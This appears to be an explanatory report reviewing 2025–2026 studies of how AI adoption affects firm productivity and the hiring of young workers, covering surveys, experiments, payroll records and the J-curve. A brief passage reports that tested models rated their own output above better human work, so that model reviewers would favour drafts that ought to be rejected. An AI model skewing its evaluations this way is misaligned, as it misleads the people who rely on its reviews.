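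The change in productivity looks real. The two estimates for revenue per employee are three points apart, and a rough calculation from their margins of error suggests that chance would rarely produce such a gap. The evidence for a change in hiring is much weaker. Employment growth was 0.3 points slower before ChatGPT and 0.7 points slower after it, a difference well within the margin of error. The mix of companies also differs between the two columns, because many in the second adopted AI only recently.

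What managers tell analysts doesn't always match what their companies do. Managers increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), so some companies counted as new adopters may only have changed how they talk. A company that already plans to shrink also has a reason to describe the plan as an AI strategy, and Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that matching cannot detect this. Some of the comparison companies surely use AI without mentioning it, which would make the measured effect too small.

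#### Firms that hire AI specialists

*Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, August 2026) measures AI investment by the share of a company's employees with AI skills, from machine learning specialists to people who work with generative AI and agents. It covers 15 years of data on listed American companies. An earlier study by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues used the same kind of measure and linked AI investment to new products and higher company value.

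From 2018 to 2024, companies that hired more AI specialists had faster productivity growth, which was not the case over the previous decade. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports that companies whose AI share grew by one standard deviation more than average had 6.2 points more growth in sales per worker over the six years and 7.5 points more growth in total factor productivity. That comes to about one extra point a year. Growth one standard deviation above average would put a company ahead of roughly five in six others.

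Babina and colleagues trace the gains to "organization capital", the knowledge that stays in a company's systems and procedures when people leave. An insurer that uses AI to sort one day's claims saves a day's work. If its specialists turn the best adjusters' judgement into a tool that every adjuster uses, the insurer can keep using that judgement after those adjusters leave. From job descriptions, the researchers estimate that 58 percent of AI jobs build this kind of knowledge, compared with 31 percent of other jobs, and they find that those AI jobs account for the productivity gains. Babina adds that the gains build up over several years.

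Acquisitions, offshoring, earlier productivity trends and the pandemic do not explain the result. It is still an association, though, and a company may hire AI specialists because its managers already expect growth. It is also weak evidence about the typical firm, which employs no AI specialists and buys its tools from firms that do.

#### Small online sellers

The largest effect comes from some of the smallest firms. In 2024 a leading Chinese e-commerce platform built a generative AI system into the software that sellers use to run their shops. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, November 2026) matched sellers that used it with similar sellers that did not, focusing on shops with annual sales below 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). Using the AI raised monthly sales by 51.6 percent, almost entirely because orders rose by 47 percent.

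The sellers reached more customers, changed their product lines faster and spent less staff time on each order. Output per hour therefore rose, but the 51.6 percent figure measures growth in sales, not productivity. The platform's complete usage records make this the best measure of adoption in any of these studies. Selection is still a concern because sellers who are about to expand have good reason to try new tools, but the result held when Barwick and colleagues checked it with a second method. They also found that AI enlarged the market instead of only moving sales between shops, which individual firms' accounts cannot normally show.

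### The studies compared

| Study | Where and when | What counts as adopting | Effect on productivity | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | US, UK, Germany, Australia; three years to winter 2025–26 | Executive reports using any AI technology | +0.29% over three years, all firms | Executives must guess what would have happened without AI |
| Baslandze and colleagues | US, 2025 | Firm spent money on AI | +0.6% implied, +1.8% reported, all firms | Same guess, and keen executives may answer more |
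| Aldasoro and colleagues | EU, with US firms for comparison; published January 2026 | Firm reports using AI | +4% | US adoption may reflect other strengths of the same kinds of firm |
| Siedschlag and Duran | Ireland, 2013–2024 | Firm reports using AI | Small, late and brief on average | Much of the period predates generative AI |
| Ropele and Tagliabracci | Italy, to 2024 | Firm reports using AI | Positive | Few adopters, most with little time to show results |
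| Rice and Guerrini | Listed firms worldwide, 2010–2025 | Two earnings calls in a row describe AI in use | −1.4 points a year before ChatGPT, +1.6 after | Managers choose what to mention |
| Babina and colleagues | Listed US firms, 2018–2024 | Growing share of staff with AI skills | About +1 point a year for a large increase | Misses firms that only buy AI |
| Barwick and colleagues | Small sellers on one Chinese platform, from 2024 | Platform's records of use | Sales +51.6%, with less staff time per order | One platform, and sales are not productivity |

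The surveys give smaller figures than the accounts partly because they average over all firms, including those that do not use AI. If all of the 0.29 percent came from the 69 percent of firms that use AI, the average gain at those firms would be about 0.4 percent. Answers from finance chiefs whose firms had invested in AI implied gains of 0.8 to 1.5 percent in 2025, depending on the sector. Those gains are close to the one percentage point a year that Babina and colleagues found at firms investing heavily in specialists.

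The accounts may also overstate the gain because they partly measure business moving from other firms to adopters, the problem Restrepo warns about. Only the Chinese study tests for this directly.

On the evidence up to 2025, annual productivity growth seems to be around one percentage point higher at committed adopters, with much smaller gains at other firms. That is modest in any single year, but if sustained for a decade it would put an adopter about 10 percent ahead of an otherwise identical competitor.

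### Which firms gain

Larger firms gain more in most of the studies. Aldasoro and colleagues found the gains concentrated in medium and large firms, and larger and better-paying British firms expect more from AI than others do. Responses from American finance chiefs imply that finance and skilled services gained the most, about 0.8 percent in 2025. In Britain, information and communications firms reported the largest gain, also 0.8 percent, over three years.

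The Chinese sellers are an exception, because the smallest shops gained the most in proportion to their size. The difference is probably due to who pays to make AI useful. Aldasoro and colleagues found that firms need to invest in software, data and staff training to get the full benefit, and a large firm can spread those costs over more sales. On the Chinese platform, someone else had already paid to build the models, collect the data and fit the tools into the sellers' software. The smallest shops had the most to gain from this because they could never have afforded it themselves.

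Babina's finding is consistent with this. Productivity rose most at companies that started with little organisation capital, so a badly organised company can still gain if it hires people who can fix that. For small firms in general, much will depend on whether suppliers of ordinary business software do what the Chinese platform did.

### How much of the evidence covers AI agents

Very little of this evidence covers the newest AI tools. The Irish and Italian data and those of Babina and colleagues end in 2024, and Rice and Guerrini's accounts end in 2025. Yotzov and colleagues and Baslandze and colleagues finished their surveys in January 2026, but the executives they surveyed were mostly describing chatbots, text generators and older machine learning.

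Software development is the main exception. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of 300 million events, such as code changes, task tickets and calendar entries, from 718 firms. The firms adopted coding assistants and later coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare recent adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. Both tools made programmers more productive at writing code. The firms' output of finished software also rose, but by less, and with agents, the work was held up because people had more code to review.

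Where researchers can compare earlier and later periods, the later estimate is higher. Babina and colleagues found no gain over one decade and a clear one in recent years, Rice and Guerrini's estimate changed from a loss to a gain, and British executives nearly doubled their estimate within a year. The small estimates from 2025 therefore don't show the limit of what agents will do. Most American firms were also still using AI lightly or not at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026). Its analysis dates mostly from June 2026 or earlier.

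The effect of agents will be harder to measure in one respect, because difference-in-differences needs a comparison group of firms that have not adopted AI. Respondents to the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expect three quarters of firms to be using AI within three years. As the remaining non-users become fewer and less typical, researchers will have to compare heavy users with light ones. That requires records of how much each firm uses AI, which platforms and AI vendors have and statistical agencies mostly do not.

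## Why do large gains on single tasks become small gains for the firm?

Companies that committed to AI seem to have gained about one percentage point of productivity a year up to 2025, and most others gained much less. Yet researchers who compare people doing the same task with and without AI often measure gains of 15 to 40 percent. Both results can be right, because a firm earns money from finished work, and a single task is only one step in producing it.

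### What the task experiments found

The best-known experiments ran before 2025, with AI that suggested text or code for a person to use. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarise three of them in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* In one of them, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant followed each customer chat and suggested replies. It raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15 percent. Novices and low-skilled agents gained 30 to 34 percent, while the most experienced gained very little.

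Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2 percent more tasks, worked 25.1 percent faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40 percent better. The researchers also set a problem they had chosen because the model would handle it badly. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) note in *Position* that consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it correctly than those without AI.

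Cui and colleagues pooled three experiments in which large companies gave an AI coding assistant to randomly selected software developers. Among the 4,867 developers in the experiments, those who used the assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, though the true increase could be anywhere from about 6 to 46 percent. Less experienced developers gained the most.

Cruces and colleagues ran an experiment in Argentina in late 2025. They asked 1,174 adults to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a fix. Without AI, the better-educated participants outscored the others by 0.55 standard deviations. With it, everyone did better and the gap shrank to 0.14. Participants who had used AI did no worse than the rest on follow-up questions that they answered without it, so they had not simply relied on it to do the thinking. The task required no knowledge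 of any particular firm, which made the comparison fair but also made the work unusually easy to give to a chatbot. Employers pay experienced staff largely for their knowledge of the firm.

In an experiment on whole businesses, Otis and colleagues offered an AI business assistant to entrepreneurs in Kenya and found no significant average effect on revenue or profit. The assistant helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly.

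### Developers who worked more slowly with AI

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two experiments with experienced workers. In the first, between February and June 2025, 16 developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took about 20 percent longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

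That mistake also casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. It may help explain why American finance chiefs reported larger gains than their own revenue and employment figures implied.

The second experiment began in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, including agents. Developers from the first study now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, and newly recruited ones 4 percent faster. Both margins of error include a slowdown. METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The experiment was therefore most likely to miss the people and tasks that gain most from AI. It was also unclear how long each task took when a developer ran several agents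 at once.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

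Randomised experiments with AI agents are still rare, partly because fewer and fewer people will agree to work without them. Records of ordinary work fill some of the gap. Chen and Stratton analysed such records and found that the amount of code increased more than the amount of finished software.

### The arithmetic for a whole firm

Suppose AI helps with 20 percent of a worker's hours and saves 30 percent of the time on that work. The worker saves 6 percent of the week. If half of the staff use AI, the average saving across the firm is 3 percent. If half of the saved time goes into extra work, the firm produces about 1.5 percent more:

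0.20 × 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.015

The 30 percent saving shrinks to 1.5 percent even though nothing went wrong. Even 1.5 percent is generous, because it assumes that equipment keeps pace with the extra work. If equipment stays the same in a firm where labour earns 60 percent of value added, value added would rise by only about 0.9 percent.

Because the four inputs multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the gain. What differs is how far each can rise.

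| Input | Starting value | Firm's gain if the input doubles | Firm's gain if the input reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in which AI helps | 20% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Time saved in those hours | 30% | 3% | 5% |
| Staff who use AI | 50% | 3% | 3% |
| Saved time that becomes output | 50% | 3% | 3% |

The share of working hours in which staff use AI matters most because it starts lowest. A firm that buys subscriptions for the other half of its staff can at best double its gain, but one that finds uses for AI throughout the working week could multiply it by five. Raising every input by half would do more than either, taking the gain from 1.5 to 7.6 percent.

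Most firms are far from that. The American workers whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed in December 2025 used AI for 1.8 hours a week. If AI cut the time for that work by 30 percent, the work would have taken about 2.6 hours without it, so the saving was almost 0.8 hours, or 2 percent of a 40-hour week. If half of the saved time became output, the gain would be about 1 percent. That falls between the two figures from American finance chiefs for 2025, 0.6 and 1.8 percent. The 30 percent and the half are guesses, so the match proves little, but the calculation shows that light use alone could account for modest gains.

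### Steps that AI does not speed up

Suppose a software feature takes 100 hours: 30 to write the code, 20 to review it, and 50 to test it, talk to customers and decide what to build. If AI halves the writing time, the feature takes 85 hours, and the team can finish 18 percent more features. Even if AI writes the code instantly, the feature still takes 70 hours, so faster coding alone can raise output by at most 43 percent. And if the AI's code is longer or harder to follow, so that review takes 30 hours instead of 20, halving the writing time raises output by only 5 percent.

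If AI halves the time an electrical firm's office manager spends on quotes, the firm still does not wire any more houses while its ten electricians are fully booked. It gains only if the manager uses the saved time for other work the firm needs, or if the firm can find an eleventh electrician.

Anthropic reported that its programmers merged eight times as much code per day into its systems in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) estimated the effect on research, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. In every model Kwa tried, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's total output. That gain is far larger than any survey of ordinary firms has found, but the eightfold increase in code is still a poor guide to it. Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

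When AI makes a task faster, people also do more of it, including work they would not otherwise have done. The research group Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long engineers' AI-assisted output would have taken without AI. It warns that the result is an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently. Suppose an engineer used to spend ten hours building one internal tool and now builds eight in the same time. Building all eight by hand would take 80 hours, which suggests a saving of 70. But if the firm would have spent at most two hours on each of the seven extra tools, they are worth at most 14 hours to it.

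### Checking and correcting

An agent may finish in minutes what takes a person an hour, but someone still has to find out whether the result is right. If *T* is the time the task takes by hand, *c* the time to check the agent's work and *p* the chance that the work is acceptable, then the person's expected time with the agent is

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *T*

When the agent fails, the person has to do the task by hand, so the agent saves time only if the time spent checking its work (*c*) is less than its success rate times the time the task takes by hand (*p* × *T*). If a task takes an hour by hand, checking takes 15 minutes and the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, the person spends 27 minutes on average and saves 55 percent. At a success rate of one in three, the person spends 55 minutes on average and saves only 5. Even a perfect agent saves only 75 percent if the person doesn't know it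 is perfect and still checks.

In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, written to promote the company's model, Google engineers Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026) describe leaving the model to speed up a software toolkit for 11 hours without supervision. They rejected four of its changes in review and accepted two, which cut the time the toolkit needs to prepare a long session by about 40 percent. The run was worthwhile despite the low success rate because the engineers could do without the rejected changes and lost only the time spent reviewing them. At the same success rate, a company that must answer every customer's complaint would have to redo two thirds of the replies.

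People who skip the check save more time but make more errors. The consultants whose accuracy fell by 19 points too often believed the model's answer. The problem grows with the volume of AI output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validation as the new bottleneck in science too, now that agents can propose hypotheses faster than researchers can test them.

### Time that workers keep

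Saved time shows up in a firm's accounts if the firm sells more with the same staff or pays for fewer hours. Neither happens automatically when staff earn a fixed salary. Someone who saves five minutes on each of eight emails may spend the 40 minutes writing a ninth more carefully, or go home on time. Some staff at the companies Anthropic interviewed hid the time they saved. The saved time benefits workers, and may be the main benefit they get from AI, but the firm's output does not change.

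Cho and colleagues put this into a formula, multiplying AI's potential by an organisational factor between 0 and 1. That factor is the product of two others, how well the hierarchy supports the people using AI and how well incentives encourage them to use it properly. If the first is 0.8 and the second 0.7, the firm gets 56 percent of what the technology offers. Nobody has measured these factors, so the formula can show why gains are lost but can't predict how much. Their more useful point is that a team has no reason to exceed its targets if managers leave them where they were before AI. Raising the targets brings out the extra output, but staff may not see why they should accept the increase, as the company that wanted its reviewers to take on twice the workload discovered.

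### Lower prices and better quality

Competition leads firms to pass some of the gain on to customers as lower prices, so that part doesn't show up in revenue per worker. The first firm to adopt AI keeps more of the gain until its rivals catch up, which could be one reason the gains at Irish firms were temporary.

Economists can recover this kind of gain by adjusting for falling prices, but improvements in quality are harder to measure. If consultants write reports that are 40 percent better and charge the same fee, their firm's output looks unchanged unless the better reports bring in more clients. Google gives away the toolkit that its model sped up, so the improvement doesn't appear in sales of the toolkit, although every company that builds on the toolkit benefits.

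When AI leads to lower prices or unmeasured improvements in quality, the gain is real but doesn't show up in the firm's accounts, so those accounts can understate what AI has done for the economy. Time lost to checking or waiting is a loss to the economy as well as to the firm.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm around a new technology means training staff, redesigning procedures and cleaning up data. Accountants mostly treat this work as an ordinary running cost, although it is closer to an investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) called the result the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity dips or lags at first, because the firm is using hours to build something that is not recorded in its accounts. Later it grows faster than actual productivity, because the firm is benefiting from that unrecorded investment.

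Suppose the electrical firm spends 1,000 of its 20,000 hours one year redesigning how it quotes, schedules and orders parts around an AI agent. The next year, it produces 3 percent more than before with the same hours.

| | Before | Year of reorganising | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on customers' work | 20,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |
| Value added in the accounts | $1,200,000 | $1,140,000 | $1,236,000 |
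| Measured productivity per hour | $60 | $57 | $61.80 |
| Productivity if reorganising counts as output | $60 | $60 | $61.80 |

The accounts show a fall of 5 percent followed by a rise of more than 8 percent, but the firm has made a single investment that cost $60,000 in lost work and returns $36,000 a year. A researcher whose data ended after the second year would conclude that AI makes firms less productive.

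The best evidence for the curve comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which uses data on American factories collected with the US Census Bureau for 2017 and 2021. Factories that adopted industrial AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. They accumulated half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. The losses were concentrated in older businesses, where about a third of them came from abandoning established ways of managing production. Factories that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others.

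This fits the J-curve, with two reservations. First, the later gains cover only factories that survived, so they leave out any that adopted AI, did badly and closed. Second, the pattern may not apply to other kinds of firms. A factory may have to stop and rearrange its production line to build in industrial AI. A law firm that buys chatbot subscriptions has much less to rearrange, so it has less reason to expect either the dip or the later rise.

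Earlier technology can also provide some of the groundwork for AI. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, compared American firms that labour-market pressure pushed towards remote work during the pandemic with firms that faced less of that pressure. A rise of 10 percentage points in the remote share of a firm's job advertisements in 2021–2022 raised the share mentioning generative AI in 2023–2024 by 0.4 points. Remote work had led firms to move their systems online and hire more technical and managerial staff. This suggests that such preparation makes AI easier to adopt, though it does not show that the firms became more productive.

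### Perhaps the gains are simply small

One weakness of the J-curve explanation is that almost any disappointing number fits it. A simpler, sceptical explanation is that staff use AI for only a couple of hours a week, the experiments chose tasks that suited it, and people overestimate the time it saves them. On this view, there is no hidden investment and productivity will not surge later.

Sceptics of the J-curve probably have the better case for the typical firm up to 2025. Most American companies expected to spend only small sums on AI in 2026. These sums leave out the time staff spend learning, but they seem too small for a major reorganisation. Few executives in the four-country survey reported any effect on productivity. If many firms had been going through a costly reorganisation, many executives should have reported a loss. The case for the J-curve is stronger at companies that hire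 AI specialists, where Babina and colleagues found that gains build up over several years.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If firms are now benefiting from earlier investments, those that reorganised in 2024 and 2025 should become more productive than other firms over the next few years, even if their use of AI stays level. If the gains are simply small, productivity should rise only as fast as firms use AI more or buy better models. British firms' estimate of their gain nearly doubled during 2026, but that does not show which explanation is right, because their use of AI and the models were also changing.

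### Where people are the limit

Agents loosen some of these constraints. They can handle far more of the week's work than a chatbot can, and they complete tasks rather than offering suggestions. At the companies that use agents most, the scarcest input is increasingly the attention of the people who decide what the agents should do and check whether they have done it.

Google has published some of the clearest figures. AI writes 75 percent of its new code, up from 50 percent in autumn 2025, and developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Yet Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. About 88 percent of code changes still needed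 a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*

The 88 percent is a share of changes, not of hours. If people used to spend two hours on each change and now spend one hour on 88 percent of them and none on the rest, their average time per change has fallen by 56 percent. The same staff could then complete more than twice as many changes. Productivity could therefore rise a great deal while the share of changes that involve a person stays high. The gain depends on how much time people spend on each change, which Google's figure does not measure.

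Google's account has since become less clear. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but it is more recent.

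Between August and October 2026, outside researchers from METR examined Anthropic's performance data, computing budgets, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

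If METR is right, the gap between task-level and firm-level gains can shrink a good deal at a company that reorganises all its work around agents. But an AI laboratory is an unusually favourable case, because its staff are expert users, much of its work is code, and tests and benchmarks check many of the results automatically. Few accountancy practices or hospitals have these advantages.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research that had no automatic check, and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent against the employee standard, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the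 same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks.

The models' weaknesses make their work harder to check. They reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the findings that mattered. An editor can correct a wrong figure in a minute, but to notice that a report has missed its most important finding, the editor has to know the material almost as well as if they had written it. The models also rated their own output above better work by people. A firm that used one model to review the others' drafts would save its staff the reading, but the reviews would tend to favour drafts that should be rejected.

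## Are firms that use AI hiring fewer people?

A firm can change its hiring plans before AI has raised its productivity much, because its managers can act on the gains they expect. The evidence of weaker hiring in *Working with AI* rested on managers' guesses. Payroll records, which employers keep for reasons unrelated to AI, show whom a firm actually paid each month.

### Payroll records for millions of Americans

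*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and since revised, uses records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. ADP's clients employ more than 26 million people. The study covers only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gives between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. This restriction keeps new ADP clients from being counted as new hiring, but it also excludes firms that opened or closed during the period, so employment in the sample grows faster than in the country as a whole.

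The economists convert each worker's job title into an occupation and rank occupations by exposure, the share of their tasks that AI could do or speed up. Their main ranking uses scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, for which OpenAI's GPT-4 rated each task in the O*NET database. Roughly, a task scores one point if a chatbot alone could halve the time it takes, half a point if the chatbot would need extra software to do so, and zero otherwise. An occupation with ten tasks, four scoring one point and two scoring half a point, would have an exposure of 0.5. The economists then divide occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed. Software developers and customer service representatives rank near the top, and nursing aides near the bottom.

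These scores measure what a language model could do, which is much more than employers use it for. By the same scores, AI could help with 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematics, but a lower share appears in Anthropic's usage records. The Stanford study therefore compares exposed occupations with other occupations, not firms that use AI with firms that don't.

### What happened to young workers

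| Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Workers aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Workers aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Workers aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Workers aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | +10% |

Employment in the jobs most exposed to AI has grown since ChatGPT appeared, only slightly more slowly than in other jobs, so the study does not support the idea that AI has caused mass unemployment. Anthropic economist Peter McCrory also saw no significant effect on the US labour market, Fortune (2026) reported in July, when the latest unemployment rate was 4.2 percent. The exception is people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

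The headline figure for that group, 19 percent, comes from two rows of the table. If young people's employment in exposed jobs had grown by 10 percent, as it did in other jobs, it would stand at 110 for every 100 in November 2022. It stands at 89, which is 19 percent lower.

The 19 percent is the gap between young workers in exposed jobs and those in other jobs, not the share who lost their jobs. Suppose a town has 1,000 young people in exposed jobs and 1,000 in other jobs, and both groups change as they did in the ADP records. The town ends up with 890 in exposed jobs and 1,100 in other jobs. Exposed jobs fell by 110, but the gap is 210 because other jobs grew by 100. Suppose instead that 100 people who would have become bookkeepers become nursing aides. The town then has 900 and 1,100, a gap of 18 percent, and all 2,000 people are still working.

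The real change lies between these cases, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most, but not all, of the decline in exposed ones. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2 percent, while every older group grew. The calculation also assumes that exposed occupations would have grown as fast as the rest without AI. A boom in hospital hiring, for example, would widen the gap between them even if no programmer lost a job.

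Most of the change came through hiring. Since 2022, workers of all ages have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop among young workers has been at least as large in exposed occupations as in others. But workers leave the 22-to-25 age group when they turn 26, so the group shrinks quickly if employers stop hiring 22-year-olds. This matches the hiring freezes that managers described to Anthropic. In California, however, Hyman and colleagues found signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

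Base pay has changed little. Starting salaries for young recruits are not clearly linked to AI exposure, and among people who stayed at one firm, pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Employers may find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut its salary. The records exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

### Comparing workers at the same firm

A raw comparison of occupations can make trouble at particular firms look like an effect of AI. This could happen if a software company lost a big client and cut its young staff by 10 percent in every occupation, while a hospital cut nobody.

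| Young staff | In exposed jobs | In other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | 80 → 72 | 20 → 18 |
| Hospital | 20 → 20 | 80 → 80 |
| Both | 100 → 92 | 100 → 98 |

Across the two firms combined, exposed jobs fall by 8 percent and other jobs by 2 percent. The difference arises only because the shrinking firm employs most of the exposed workers. Within each firm, exposed and other jobs change at the same rate, so a within-firm comparison correctly shows no gap.

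An earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, November 2025) compares workers in more and less AI-exposed occupations within the same firm, across tens of thousands of firms. Its regression includes a separate term for every firm in every month, which controls for anything that affects all of a firm's staff at once, such as a lost client, a merger or a rise in borrowing costs. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations still fell by 16 percent relative to their less exposed colleagues. For older workers, the differences were small and could have been zero.

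The 16 percent figure has held up less well than the raw gap. For the August 2026 revision, the economists improved the way they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing titles, which affected roughly 30 percent of the records. The within-firm estimates still point to a decline for young exposed workers, but their precision now varies with the size of the firms in the sample. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports this and now leads with the simpler comparison of occupations.

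On the simpler measure, the gap in these records widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026, not from 16 to 19 percent. But that measure doesn't remove shocks to particular firms, so the paper's best evidence that such shocks don't explain the gap is weaker than it was a year ago.

### Where AI does the task

The Stanford study also tests whether the kind of AI use matters for employment, which bears directly on Acemoglu's argument. For each occupation, the economists take the shares of related Claude conversations that Anthropic classifies as automation and as augmentation. They relate these shares, and total use of Claude, to changes in employment.

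Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 points less in occupations with an automation share one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 4 points for people aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. A higher augmentation share had no clear link with employment of the youngest workers, but employment of people in their forties grew about 2 points more in occupations where that share was higher. Newer usage data, up to April 2026, give similar results.

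This is what the displacement effect would look like if AI mostly took over tasks that firms used to give to beginners. Interest rates and the pandemic don't easily explain it, since there is no obvious reason either would affect occupations differently depending on how people use Claude. But offshoring might explain it, because people may hand over whole tasks to Claude in occupations where the work is already standardised, and firms can also send standardised work abroad.

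Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the reason may lie in the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is found in textbooks and written procedures, and language models have been trained on most of it. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, such as knowing which clients get upset about a late invoice. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers has grown faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the pattern for experienced workers remains after adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

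### Other explanations

The economists adjusted for other differences between occupations to test whether these explained the gap. They used firms that appear in the records back to January 2018 and compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
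| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 points (borderline) |
| All three | −8.0 points (could be zero) |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms often cut hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts young workers most. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and adjusting for sensitivity barely changes the estimate. However, the sensitivity scores come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss how much software firms depended on cheap borrowing. The gap also kept widening after rates stopped rising and began to fall, which is more convincing evidence against interest rates as the cause.

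The gap doesn't seem to come mainly from technology companies recruiting heavily during the pandemic and then cutting back. It is almost unchanged when the economists drop all computing occupations, and only slightly smaller when they drop technology firms. These results also count against the theory that the gap comes from a 2022 change in US tax law, which made programmers more expensive to employ by stopping firms from deducting all their software development costs immediately.

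Some economists argue that firms with remote staff hire fewer beginners because beginners are hard to train from a distance. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. The Stanford team followed their method as closely as it could and still found a link with AI in the ADP records. Nobody has yet established why the two datasets give different results.

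**The decline began before November 2022.** Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed jobs, since much of the exposed work can be done at home. The gain peaked at about 13 points in mid-2020. By November 2022 employment had fallen back to its 2018–2019 level, and it then fell another 17 points, to about 30 points below the peak.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues make a good argument that the pandemic doesn't explain everything: if the fall were only a pandemic boom unwinding, it should have stopped at the level where the boom began. But the fall averaged a little over 5 points a year before ChatGPT appeared and a little under 5 points a year afterwards, so it did not visibly speed up. Either AI's effect replaced the pandemic's at about the time the pandemic's ran out, and at about the same pace, or some slower force has been at work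 since 2020. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University, whose own paper finds that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT, takes the lack of a jump as a reason to doubt that AI is responsible. However, firms adopted AI over several years, so its effect could have been gradual and produced no jump.

Adjusting for the share of college graduates halves the gap, but the result is hard to interpret because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35 percent. The smaller figure is the better estimate if graduates are struggling for some unrelated reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI harms graduates because it can do what they learned at college, the adjustment removes part of the effect being measured.

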